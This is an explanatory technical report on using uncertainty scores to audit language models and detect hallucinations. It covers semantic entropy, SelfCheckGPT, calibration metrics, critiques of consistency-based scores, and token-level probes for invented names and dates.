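# Using uncertainty estimates to audit language models and detect hallucinations in deployed systems

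## What a language model's uncertainty is and how a hallucination detector is scored

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their text is fluent whether or not it is true, and sometimes a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) lists several consequences, including fabricated legal precedents, false statements in news articles, and a risk to human life in medical fields such as radiology.

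One way to catch such statements is to look for signs that the model was unsure when it produced them. The study of these signs is called uncertainty quantification. Its basic tool is the uncertainty score, a number for each answer that is higher when the model appears less sure of it. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it also works on questions that no one has checked. But a false answer can still get a low score, because a model that picked up a common misconception from its training data may repeat it every time with apparent confidence.

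### How a model turns probabilities into an answer

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and the text it has produced so far, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model assigns 0.6 to Canberra, 0.3 to Sydney and 0.1 to Melbourne (the figures are invented). A decoding procedure then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so this model would answer "Sydney" in about three runs out of ten.

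A setting called temperature, T, controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. It divides the model's numbers before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the three cities get about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they get 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Another common setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p. With p = 0.8, Melbourne is excluded. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

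This is the main reason the same question can yield different answers. In a medical example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model given identical instructions and asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

A model's answers can still vary at temperature 0, even though it then always picks the most probable token. The AI company Thinking Machines traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so the server's load can change a user's answer. Rephrasing the question is a separate cause of variation, because the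 new wording gives the model a different input and therefore different probabilities.

### Entropy

Entropy is the standard measure of how widely a set of probabilities is spread. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

If a model gives only two answers to a question, each half the time, the entropy (with logarithms to base 2) is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. If it gives one of them 90% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If it always gives the same answer, the entropy is 0, whether that answer is true or false.

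Entropy is calculated for a question as a whole, whereas *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "confidence" for a single answer. A low-entropy question can therefore still produce a low-confidence answer. In the nine-to-one case, one user in ten receives the answer to which the model gave a probability of only 0.1. That answer will pass a detector that scores questions, but a detector that scores individual answers may catch it.

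The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of ten tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of only 0.35. Many methods therefore average over the tokens, so that an answer does not score lower merely because it is longer. Entropy over strings also counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, although they mean the same thing.

### Four places to look for a score, and the access each needs

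*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts published methods into four families by the source of their uncertainty estimate. The first uses the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The second asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. The third examines the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that pass between its layers, often with a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property such as likely falsehood. The fourth asks the model to state its confidence, for instance as a number between 0 and 100.

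The methods an auditor can use depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the text of the answers, which is enough to compare repeated answers and to ask the model about its confidence. Gray-box access adds some internal signals, typically token probabilities. White-box access, which probes require, means the auditor runs the model on their own machines and can inspect all of it. These labels vary across the literature. Liu and colleagues, for example, use only two of them and classify token probabilities as white-box.

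Commercial services don't always provide token probabilities. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the error that GPT-5 series models returned when token probabilities were requested ("logprobs are not supported with reasoning models"), though another user did receive some from GPT-5.1. Testing what a given model returns is therefore worthwhile before planning an audit around it.

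Asking the model a question ten times takes roughly ten times as much compute as asking once. A probe adds almost no compute per answer, but someone has to label its training examples, and it may do worse on questions unlike them.

### Flagging one answer and auditing a system

One use of an uncertainty score is to flag answers at run time. An operator chooses a threshold, and the score and threshold together make a detector, which flags every answer that scores above the threshold. The system can then withhold the answer, look for supporting documents, or refer the case to a person.

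The second use is an audit, which studies the whole system to estimate how often it errs, where and why. Flagging only requires that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. To estimate an error rate from the scores alone, an auditor also needs to know what share of the answers that score 0.3, for example, are wrong. Researchers measure these two properties separately and call them ranking and calibration.

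### Ranking: AUROC and the prediction rejection ratio

The most common measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a system gives five answers. The two wrong ones score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three right ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

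AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require a threshold, but an operator still has to choose one. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 catches both errors but raises one false alarm, while a threshold of 0.6 raises no false alarms but misses an error.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones will flag 16 errors and 98 correct answers. A reviewer may well find those flags useless, even though the detector's AUROC could be high.

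Kang and colleagues ran a range of methods on 1,000 trivia questions (from the TriviaQA test) and 1,000 arithmetic word problems (from GSM8K), with two models that date from 2024. One method from each family gives an idea of typical AUROC values:

| Signal | Method | Trivia, LLaMA-3 8B | Arithmetic, LLaMA-3 8B | Trivia, GPT-4o-mini | Arithmetic, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, weighted by relevance to the question | MARS | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.735 |
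| Disagreement among repeated answers | Eccentricity | 0.809 | 0.703 | 0.817 | 0.754 |
| Internal activations, read by a trained probe | SAPLMA | 0.850 | 0.815 | no access | no access |
| The model's stated confidence | Verbalized confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.836 | 0.652 |

The probe scores highest wherever it can be run, but it learned from labelled examples and the other three methods did not. Of those three, stated confidence scores highest on trivia with GPT-4o-mini but close to chance on arithmetic with LLaMA, so a good AUROC on one task is weak evidence about another. Any mistakes in judging which answers were right also affect all these figures, and the judge is now often another language model.

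The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) asks a more practical question: how much better do the remaining answers get if the system throws out the most uncertain ones first? Plot the average quality of the answers that remain against the share thrown out, and take the area under the curve. Then

PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection).

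The PRR is 0 for random rejection, 1 for perfect rejection, and negative for a score that does worse than random. In the five-answer example, accuracy starts at 3/5 and becomes 3/4, 2/3, 1 and 1 as answers are rejected one at a time. Perfect rejection would give 3/5, 3/4, 1, 1 and 1, and random rejection would stay at 3/5 on average. Using the mean of the five points as the area under each curve gives a PRR of 0.75.

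Unlike AUROC, PRR can handle graded quality, such as how good a translation is, as well as right and wrong. Studies do not all compute PRR over the same range of rejections, and values from two papers are comparable only if they do. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) counts only the first 50% of rejections, on the grounds that few real systems could discard more than half of their answers and still be useful. This cut-off lowers the PRR for the five answers from 0.75 to 0.39, even though their scores stay the same.

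### Calibration

A confidence measure is calibrated if about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. If a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and ten with 60% confidence, and gets six right in each group, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.15.

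Ranking depends on the order of the scores and calibration depends on their values, so a detector can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a model assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, and half of its answers are wrong. The AUROC is 1, and a threshold at 97% separates the right answers from the wrong ones, but average confidence is 97% while accuracy is only 50%. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that the opposite failure is also possible. A system that is right 70% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer has no calibration error, but its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

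Many uncertainty scores, such as entropy, are not probabilities. To read them as error rates, an auditor must first fit a conversion on a sample of answers whose correctness is known. Kang and colleagues also use "calibration" to mean rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling makes two methods easier to compare, but it does not make a score of 0.3 mean a 30% chance of error.

There is less published evidence on calibration than on ranking. Liang and colleagues surveyed 159 papers, of which 146 tested scores against the correctness of answers, and 81 of those reported only ranking measures. Someone choosing a run-time flag will find plenty of evidence, but an auditor will usually still have to do the calibration work.

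### Uncertainty in the question and uncertainty in the model

A high score alone is not enough to tell why the answers vary. Statisticians distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the task or the question. For example, "What is the capital of this country?", a question from Liu and colleagues, has no single answer unless the country is specified, and more training would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. It arises, for example, when a model trained mostly on English text has to work in a language that was rare in its training data.

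The distinction matters to a detector because only the second kind is a sign of error. A model asked to name a city in France may answer Lyon, then Nice, then Lille. Its entropy is high, but every answer is correct. The formal version of the distinction, covered later, is hard to apply to language models. Liu and colleagues argue that two categories are not enough for these models, because sampling tokens at random also adds variation.

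### Names for errors

"Hallucination" has no agreed definition. The term first described text that was unfaithful to a source document, and later authors extended it to false claims about the world, breaches of instructions and faulty logic (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*). As defined at the start of this report, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. This includes errors about the world and about a supplied document, but not answers in which the model says that it does not know.

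"Confabulation" is more treacherous, because careful authors have given it nearly opposite meanings. For Farquhar and colleagues it is a wrong answer that is arbitrary, one that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They expressly set it apart from errors that a model makes consistently. For Kim and colleagues it is a confident wrong answer that no rephrasing and no change of sampling settings will correct. (Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.) The US standards institute NIST is broader than either: its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the word to any false content that a system presents with confidence, and to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the system produced earlier. Plain descriptions avoid the clash:

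| Plain name | Meaning | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary error | A wrong answer that changes from sample to sample | "Confabulation" in Farquhar and colleagues |
| Persistent error | A confident wrong answer that survives every rephrasing tried | "Confabulation" in Kim and colleagues |
| Wording-dependent error | A wrong answer that some rephrasing corrects | "Semantic illusion" in Kim and colleagues |
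| Expressed uncertainty | The model says that it does not know or is unsure | "UNK" in Kim and colleagues |

The two vocabularies classify the Sotorasib answer differently. Farquhar and colleagues use it as their leading example of a confabulation, while Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion because the model does sometimes give the right answer. The plain names can also both apply to the same error. A model may invent a different function for an obscure protein each time and never give the true one, however the question is phrased. Resampling would mark that error as arbitrary, and rephrasing would mark it as persistent.

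## Semantic entropy: measuring disagreement among sampled answers

Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it with the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", there would be nothing to merge and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

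Using semantic entropy to detect errors assumes that a model will usually repeat a fact it has learned, even if the wording varies, but may guess something different each time if it hasn't learned the fact.

### How the algorithm works

An auditor scores a question by asking the model for several answers at a temperature high enough for them to vary. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten at temperature 1. They also draw one at temperature 0.1 as the model's best answer, and check only that one for correctness. Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, whereas Farquhar and colleagues found that the details of sampling mattered little.

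A program then groups answers that entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true. Entailment has to hold in both directions because a precise answer also entails vaguer ones. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so the program puts them in separate groups. A second language model judges entailment. It can be a small model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral (a task called natural language inference), or a general chat model with a suitable prompt. It reads the question along with each answer, because an answer like "Paris" is not a complete claim on its own.

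The program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group and opens a new group if none matches. Ten answers need 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping by hand on 300 generated answers and found it right in 92.7% of cases on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

The grouping rule itself causes some mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The date entails the year but not the other way round, so the program formed two groups and flagged a correct answer.

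The third step is the entropy. In the simpler version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, each group's probability is its share of the samples. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Other splits give these values:

| How ten answers divide | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
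| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 8, 2 | 0.50 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 |

Ten identical wrong answers score 0, exactly like ten identical right ones.

The other version also uses token probabilities. It gives each sampled answer a probability, averaged over its tokens, and adds these up within each group. Because of the averaging, the sums can exceed 1, so the program rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the six answers in the largest group have a probability of 0.8 each and the other four 0.3 each. The group sums are then 4.8, 0.9 and 0.3, which rescale to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.61. The two versions performed about equally well in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, so an auditor who sees only the text of the answers loses little.

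Finally, the operator sets a threshold. With ten samples and the counting version, a threshold of 0.4 nats flags any case where fewer than nine answers agree.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested the measure on OPT, a family of open models, at sizes up to 30 billion parameters. They used 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which the model had to answer from memory, and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, which come with a passage containing the answer. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It did better than entropy over strings, word overlap among the samples, and P(True), a method that shows the model a proposed answer and measures the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

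In the same experiment, the signal came from the model giving more distinct answers to questions it got wrong. It gave 3.9 on average to the trivia questions it got wrong and 1.9 to those it got right. Counting the distinct answers gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, not far below semantic entropy, but only 0.66 on CoQA.

In the broader 2024 study, published in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues tested six models (Llama 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon in two, and Mistral 7B) on five datasets of trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school arithmetic, with 400 test questions from each. They left out the passages that accompany some of the questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, against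 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.687 for a probe trained on the model's final activations. Semantic entropy's average AUROC was similar across model families and sizes, between 0.78 and 0.81.

The probe's performance dropped more when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, which favors a method that needs no training. But this isn't conclusive, because a different probe came out ahead in the comparison by Kang and colleagues.

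These AUROC values count every wrong answer as an error to catch, including those that a model repeats consistently. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard them as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors, which are its target. They also infer from the score's success that arbitrary errors make up a large part of these models' mistakes. That inference is reasonable for the models of 2023, but they did not directly count arbitrary and consistent errors.

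### Splitting a long answer into claims

Two sampled paragraphs may agree on some claims and differ on others. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because the model may write about a person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. The samples then differ even if the model is certain of every fact.

Farquhar and colleagues get around this by turning each claim back into questions. They tested the procedure on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. It works as follows:

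1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The program groups the three answers together with the original claim and computes the entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

The grouping rule is looser here because the entailment model misses some matches between short answers. Two answers count as equivalent if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. If more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the question gets the maximum score.

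The 21 biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of which the researchers found to be false. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Once the system had rejected the most uncertain 20%, however, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True). The test is small, and the researchers name the question-writing step as the main source of mistakes, since the questions sometimes miss the point of the claim. The method also takes a lot of computation. It generates 18 new answers per claim, or nearly 130 for an average biography of seven claims, before any entailment checks.

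### SelfCheckGPT

A month after the first paper on semantic entropy, a group in Cambridge published *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which describes a similar method that does not need questions. The model writes the whole passage again 20 times at temperature 1, and each sentence of the original is checked against every new passage. A sentence is probably true if most of the new passages support it, and probably invented if they contradict it or leave it out.

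The researchers tried five ways of making the comparison. The most accurate asks a chat model whether the new passage supports the sentence, and counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average. If 13 of the 20 passages fail to support it and the other seven do, the score is 0.65. A cheaper variant uses an entailment model, which gives each passage's contradiction score as

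P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)),

where z_c and z_e are the model's raw outputs for "contradiction" and "entailment". The other three variants measure similarity between sentences, generate multiple-choice questions about the passage, or count how rarely the words of the sentence occur in the new passages.

Unlike semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT scores a particular statement, so it can flag the rare answer that a low-entropy question sometimes produces.

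For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly biographies, and annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. Only 27% were accurate. Manakul and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flagged sentences that are false over all levels of strictness. The baseline is 73%, the share of all sentences that are false, because random flagging would score that much. The harder test, in the second column of figures, is to detect sentences that are entirely wrong. It excludes passages that GPT-3 made up from start to finish.

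| Signal | Any false sentence | Entirely false sentence, harder test | True sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3's least probable token in the sentence | 87.5% | 35.9% | 50.5% |
| 20 new passages, entailment model | 92.5% | 45.2% | 66.1% |
| 20 new passages, chat model | 93.4% | 53.2% | 67.1% |
| First paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, chat model | 93.6% | 65.3% | 73.1% |

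In the last row, the researchers replaced the model's 20 samples with a true source. This hardly improves the results in the first column but improves them a good deal in the harder test, which suggests that some of the false sentences there agree with the samples and conflict only with the facts.

The method needs fewer than 20 samples. The correlation between its passage scores and the human scores was 0.78 with 20 samples and 0.76 with four.

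### Fewer samples

Semantic entropy also multiplies the compute needed for each answer, because it requires resampling. Some researchers avoid the resampling by training probes to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, keep the resampling but get more information from each sample.

The counting version is crude when samples are few. With two, it can only return 0 (the answers agree) or 0.69 (they differ), and two matching answers are poor evidence that a model would give the same answer every time. The Spotify researchers instead use Bayesian statistics. They start from a belief about how the probability might be spread over the possible meanings, update it with each sample, and report the entropy to expect given that belief. If there are K possible meanings, N samples have been drawn and n_j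 of them have meaning j, the expected entropy is

E[H] = ψ(N + Kα + 1) − Σ_j [(n_j + α)/(N + Kα)] ψ(n_j + α + 1),

where α sets the strength of the initial belief that all meanings are equally likely, and ψ is a standard function (the digamma function) that grows roughly like a logarithm. Take three possible meanings and α = 1. After two matching answers the expected entropy is 0.78 nats, and after ten it is 0.47. The counting version would give 0 both times.

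Three additions make this practical:

- **Token probabilities.** A meaning must be at least as probable as all the different wordings of it that have turned up so far. If the first sampled answer already has a probability of 0.95, the entropy has to be low, which is why the method gives a usable score even from one sample.
- **The number of meanings.** Nobody knows K in advance, so the method learns how many meanings are typical from a separate set of prompts (200 per dataset in the experiments).
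- **A stopping rule.** The program keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so difficult questions get more samples than easy ones.

Ciosek and colleagues tested the estimator with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B on four of the five datasets from the *Nature* study. It matched the AUROC of the original method with 41% fewer samples on average. Its advantage was largest with the fewest samples. On TriviaQA with Llama 2, the Bayesian estimator scored 0.737 with two samples, compared with 0.670 for the counting version. With five samples, the scores were 0.763 and 0.734. With Mistral and two samples, however, P(True) did better on the Google questions (0.731 against 0.705). The Bayesian estimator also requires token probabilities, which the counting version does not.

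### The Calibrated Entropy Score: one answer instead of ten

In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues at JPMorganChase (2026) use a single answer instead of resampling. They compute the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each step, so a 40-token answer has 40 entropies. Earlier methods use only the average of these values. The researchers found that the shape of their distribution also differs between right and wrong answers, even after they subtract the average.

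Their Calibrated Entropy Score compares the list with a reference distribution. To build the reference, they collect answers that a judge (a person or a language model) has marked as correct and pool the entropies of all their tokens. F₀(z) is then the share of pooled tokens with an entropy of z or less. The score for a new answer is

CES = √(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy)).

Suppose an answer's mean entropy is higher than that of 70% of the reference tokens, and its most uncertain token has higher entropy than 98% of them. The score is √(0.70 × 0.98) = 0.83. The score includes the maximum to catch answers that are fluent except at one point, such as a date, because one uncertain token barely moves the mean. If there is no judge to label answers, the reference can include all answers, right and wrong, provided that wrong ones are rare. In the experiments, this version did as well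 as the one with labels.

The method also comes with mathematical guarantees. One concerns the reference itself: with 300 correct answers, the chance that the estimated F₀ is off by more than 0.1 at any point is below 0.5%. Another limits false alarms. If the threshold is √F₀(μ), for some μ above the mean entropy μ₀ of correct answers, then the chance of flagging a correct answer of m tokens is at most

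exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (ln d)²),

where d is the size of the vocabulary. A similar bound covers missed errors, as long as wrong answers have a higher mean and a higher maximum entropy than right ones.

The false-alarm bound shrinks exponentially with answer length, but slowly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a gap of 0.5 nats between μ and μ₀, the bound is 69% for an answer of 100 tokens and 2.3% for one of 1,000. The experiments capped answers at 128 or 256 tokens, and at that length an operator would still have to measure the false-alarm rate on real data. The proofs also assume that the entropies of successive tokens are independent, which is only roughly true. Villani and colleagues found a low correlation between neighbouring tokens (a median of 0.06), and about four answers in five passed a test for independence.

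They tested the score on ten models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4.1, and eight question-answering benchmarks, and compared it with 16 other measures. Its median AUROC was 0.653. In a statistical comparison of ranks across the 80 model-benchmark pairs, it did not differ significantly from semantic entropy and several other methods that draw ten samples per question. It outperformed semantic entropy in 72% of the pairs. This supports the claim that a score based on one answer can perform as well as methods that sample ten.

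It is less clear that the new score accounts for the difference. Perplexity, a much older measure based on the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, had a median of 0.652. The researchers also computed the AUROC on the same answers they used to build the reference, so the figures might be slightly lower on new data. A median of about 0.65 is modest for any of these methods, and well below the 0.79 that semantic entropy reached in the *Nature* study.

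### Consistency and truth

*Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, ICML 2026) objects to the whole approach. It argues that most uncertainty scores for language models are a form of unsupervised clustering, which sorts unlabelled items by similarity. Clustering can measure how tightly items group together, but without labels it can't check whether a group is correct. The paper argues that these scores likewise measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are true.

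Semantic entropy fits the description because it explicitly groups answers into clusters. The argument also covers methods that treat the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers. A common score of this type adds up max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of a matrix derived from the links. If every pair of answers is either identical in meaning or unrelated, the sum equals the number of distinct meanings.

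P(True) is a harder case because it doesn't compare answers. Chen and colleagues concede that the mechanism is different but argue that P(True) tests whether an answer falls in a region of the model's internal states associated with confidence. They support this with a plot in which answers with high and low P(True) occupy different regions. This is weak evidence because the model computes P(True) from those same internal states, so we would expect some separation even without anything like clustering.

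The practical danger is a model that is consistently wrong. In an example from the conference slides of Chen and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" three times, so the user trusts it. The paper also reports that scores change with settings such as the temperature and the number of samples. It adds that no one can observe how uncertain a model "should" be, so researchers judge the scores by how well they predict correctness. The results depend on how the researchers decide which answers are correct, and the ranking of methods can change with the cut-off they choose.

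As evidence that the scores are unreliable, Chen and colleagues compared the questions that different methods rate as most uncertain, using the model Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions. In the top 10%, semantic entropy and the network score shared about 24 of every 100 questions on each list, a ratio of 0.13 between shared questions and all questions on either list. Semantic entropy and P(True) shared about 15 of every 100, where chance alone would give 10. An auditor who switches methods would therefore send largely different questions to reviewers. But the finding fits poorly with the claim that the methods are all versions of the same thing, since near-identical measures should agree more.

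*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for the central point by looking only at questions for which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is 0 for all of these questions, so it can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The paper reports that nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong in some datasets. The error rate for each test can be inferred from the area under semantic entropy's precision-recall curve, which equals the share of correct answers when every score is the same. For Qwen3-8B, about 44% of the unanimous answers were wrong on a set of Chinese factual questions and 25% on TriviaQA. For the larger ERNIE-21B, the figures were about 23% and 14%.

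Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only arbitrary errors, and they state that consistent errors need a separate solution. On this reading, the critique describes a limit they had already acknowledged, and it applies mainly to people who use the score as a general test of truth.

Chen and colleagues anticipate a version of this reply, namely that an uncertainty score should measure what a model believes and that a false belief is the model's fault. They answer that a safeguard is useful only if it separates right answers from wrong ones, and that researchers already accept this standard when they compute AUROC against correctness. The *Nature* study also computed AUROC this way.

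Another reply is that consistency predicts correctness well enough to be useful. The evidence for this is solid but uneven. It includes the results from 2023 and 2024, and Ma and colleagues later tested models from 2025 and found AUROC values between 0.70 and 0.77 for semantic entropy over all their questions, including those where the sampled answers all agreed. But Villani and colleagues found only 0.55 to 0.68 for the counting version with GPT-4o-mini, depending on the benchmark. Answers can also differ because a question is ambiguous or has several valid answers, so variation isn't always a sign of error.

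Chen and colleagues respond that a good AUROC can hide the worst failures, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model's samples always agree when it is right, but across 100 questions it gets wrong, they disagree on 70 and agree on 30. The 70 errors score above every right answer and the other 30 tie with the right answers, so the AUROC is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85. Yet no threshold catches any of the 30 without also flagging every right answer. The average AUROC of 0.79 in the *Nature* study is therefore compatible with a large share of undetectable errors. Kim and colleagues have since measured how often uncertainty scores miss persistent errors.

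Clustering is probably not the cause of the problem. The Calibrated Entropy Score forms no clusters, yet Villani and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish wrong answers from right ones when both have the same entropies, which can happen when the model learned from incorrect data. These methods lack information from outside the model. Chen and colleagues therefore exempt probes trained on answers of known correctness, and recommend checking individual claims against search engines, databases or formal proofs.

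Ma and colleagues close some of the gap by replacing the probabilities in semantic entropy with logits, the raw numbers the model computes before the softmax, on the theory that these are larger for material the model knows well. When all the sampled answers agreed, this method gave AUROC values between 0.59 and 0.67, while semantic entropy was no better than chance. Logits therefore provide a weak signal of confident errors.

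Chen and colleagues propose evaluating a detector by fixing its false-alarm rate at a very low level, such as 0.1%, and reporting the share of errors it still catches. They also suggest computing AUROC separately for the answers with the lowest uncertainty, which users are most likely to trust.

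## Probes that flag false names and dates while a long answer is being written

Probes use a model's internal activations, while semantic entropy and related methods use its output. Probes don't need repeated answers, so they can run while the model writes.

A long answer, such as a page of legal or medical advice, may contain fifty names, dates and references, including a few invented ones. A single score for the page would not show which ones are invented. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model produces it.

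These probes flag false entities, such as people, organisations, dates and citations, rather than false claims. A claim is often complete only at the end of its sentence, but a name or date occupies a specific span of tokens, so a detector can mark it immediately. The probes can miss errors that contain no false entity. For example, "Marie Curie discovered penicillin" names a real person and a real drug, but the connection between them is wrong.

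### Turning web searches into training labels

Training the probes requires long answers in which every token is labeled. To get them, the researchers used LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts that request facts, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, called LongFact++. The new prompts cover specialist topics, famous people, landmark court cases and requests for citations. The researchers also added an instruction to include as many names, numbers and dates as possible, which gives the model many chances to produce false ones.

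Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then marks the entities in each answer, searches the web for evidence, and labels each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers count the last two as hallucinated. Each token inside an entity takes the entity's label, and all other tokens count as background.

These labels contain a fair number of mistakes. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. The researchers also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 729 of them (81%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Counting "insufficient information" as false probably also biases the labels, because a true but obscure name that the search fails to find goes into the training data as a hallucination.

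### From token scores to entity scores

The simplest version is a linear probe. If hᵢ is the list of activations for token i at one layer of the model, the probe computes

pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b),

where w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, training sets only 4,097 numbers.

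An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because an error is often confined to part of the entity. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and averaging over the phrase would weaken the signal.

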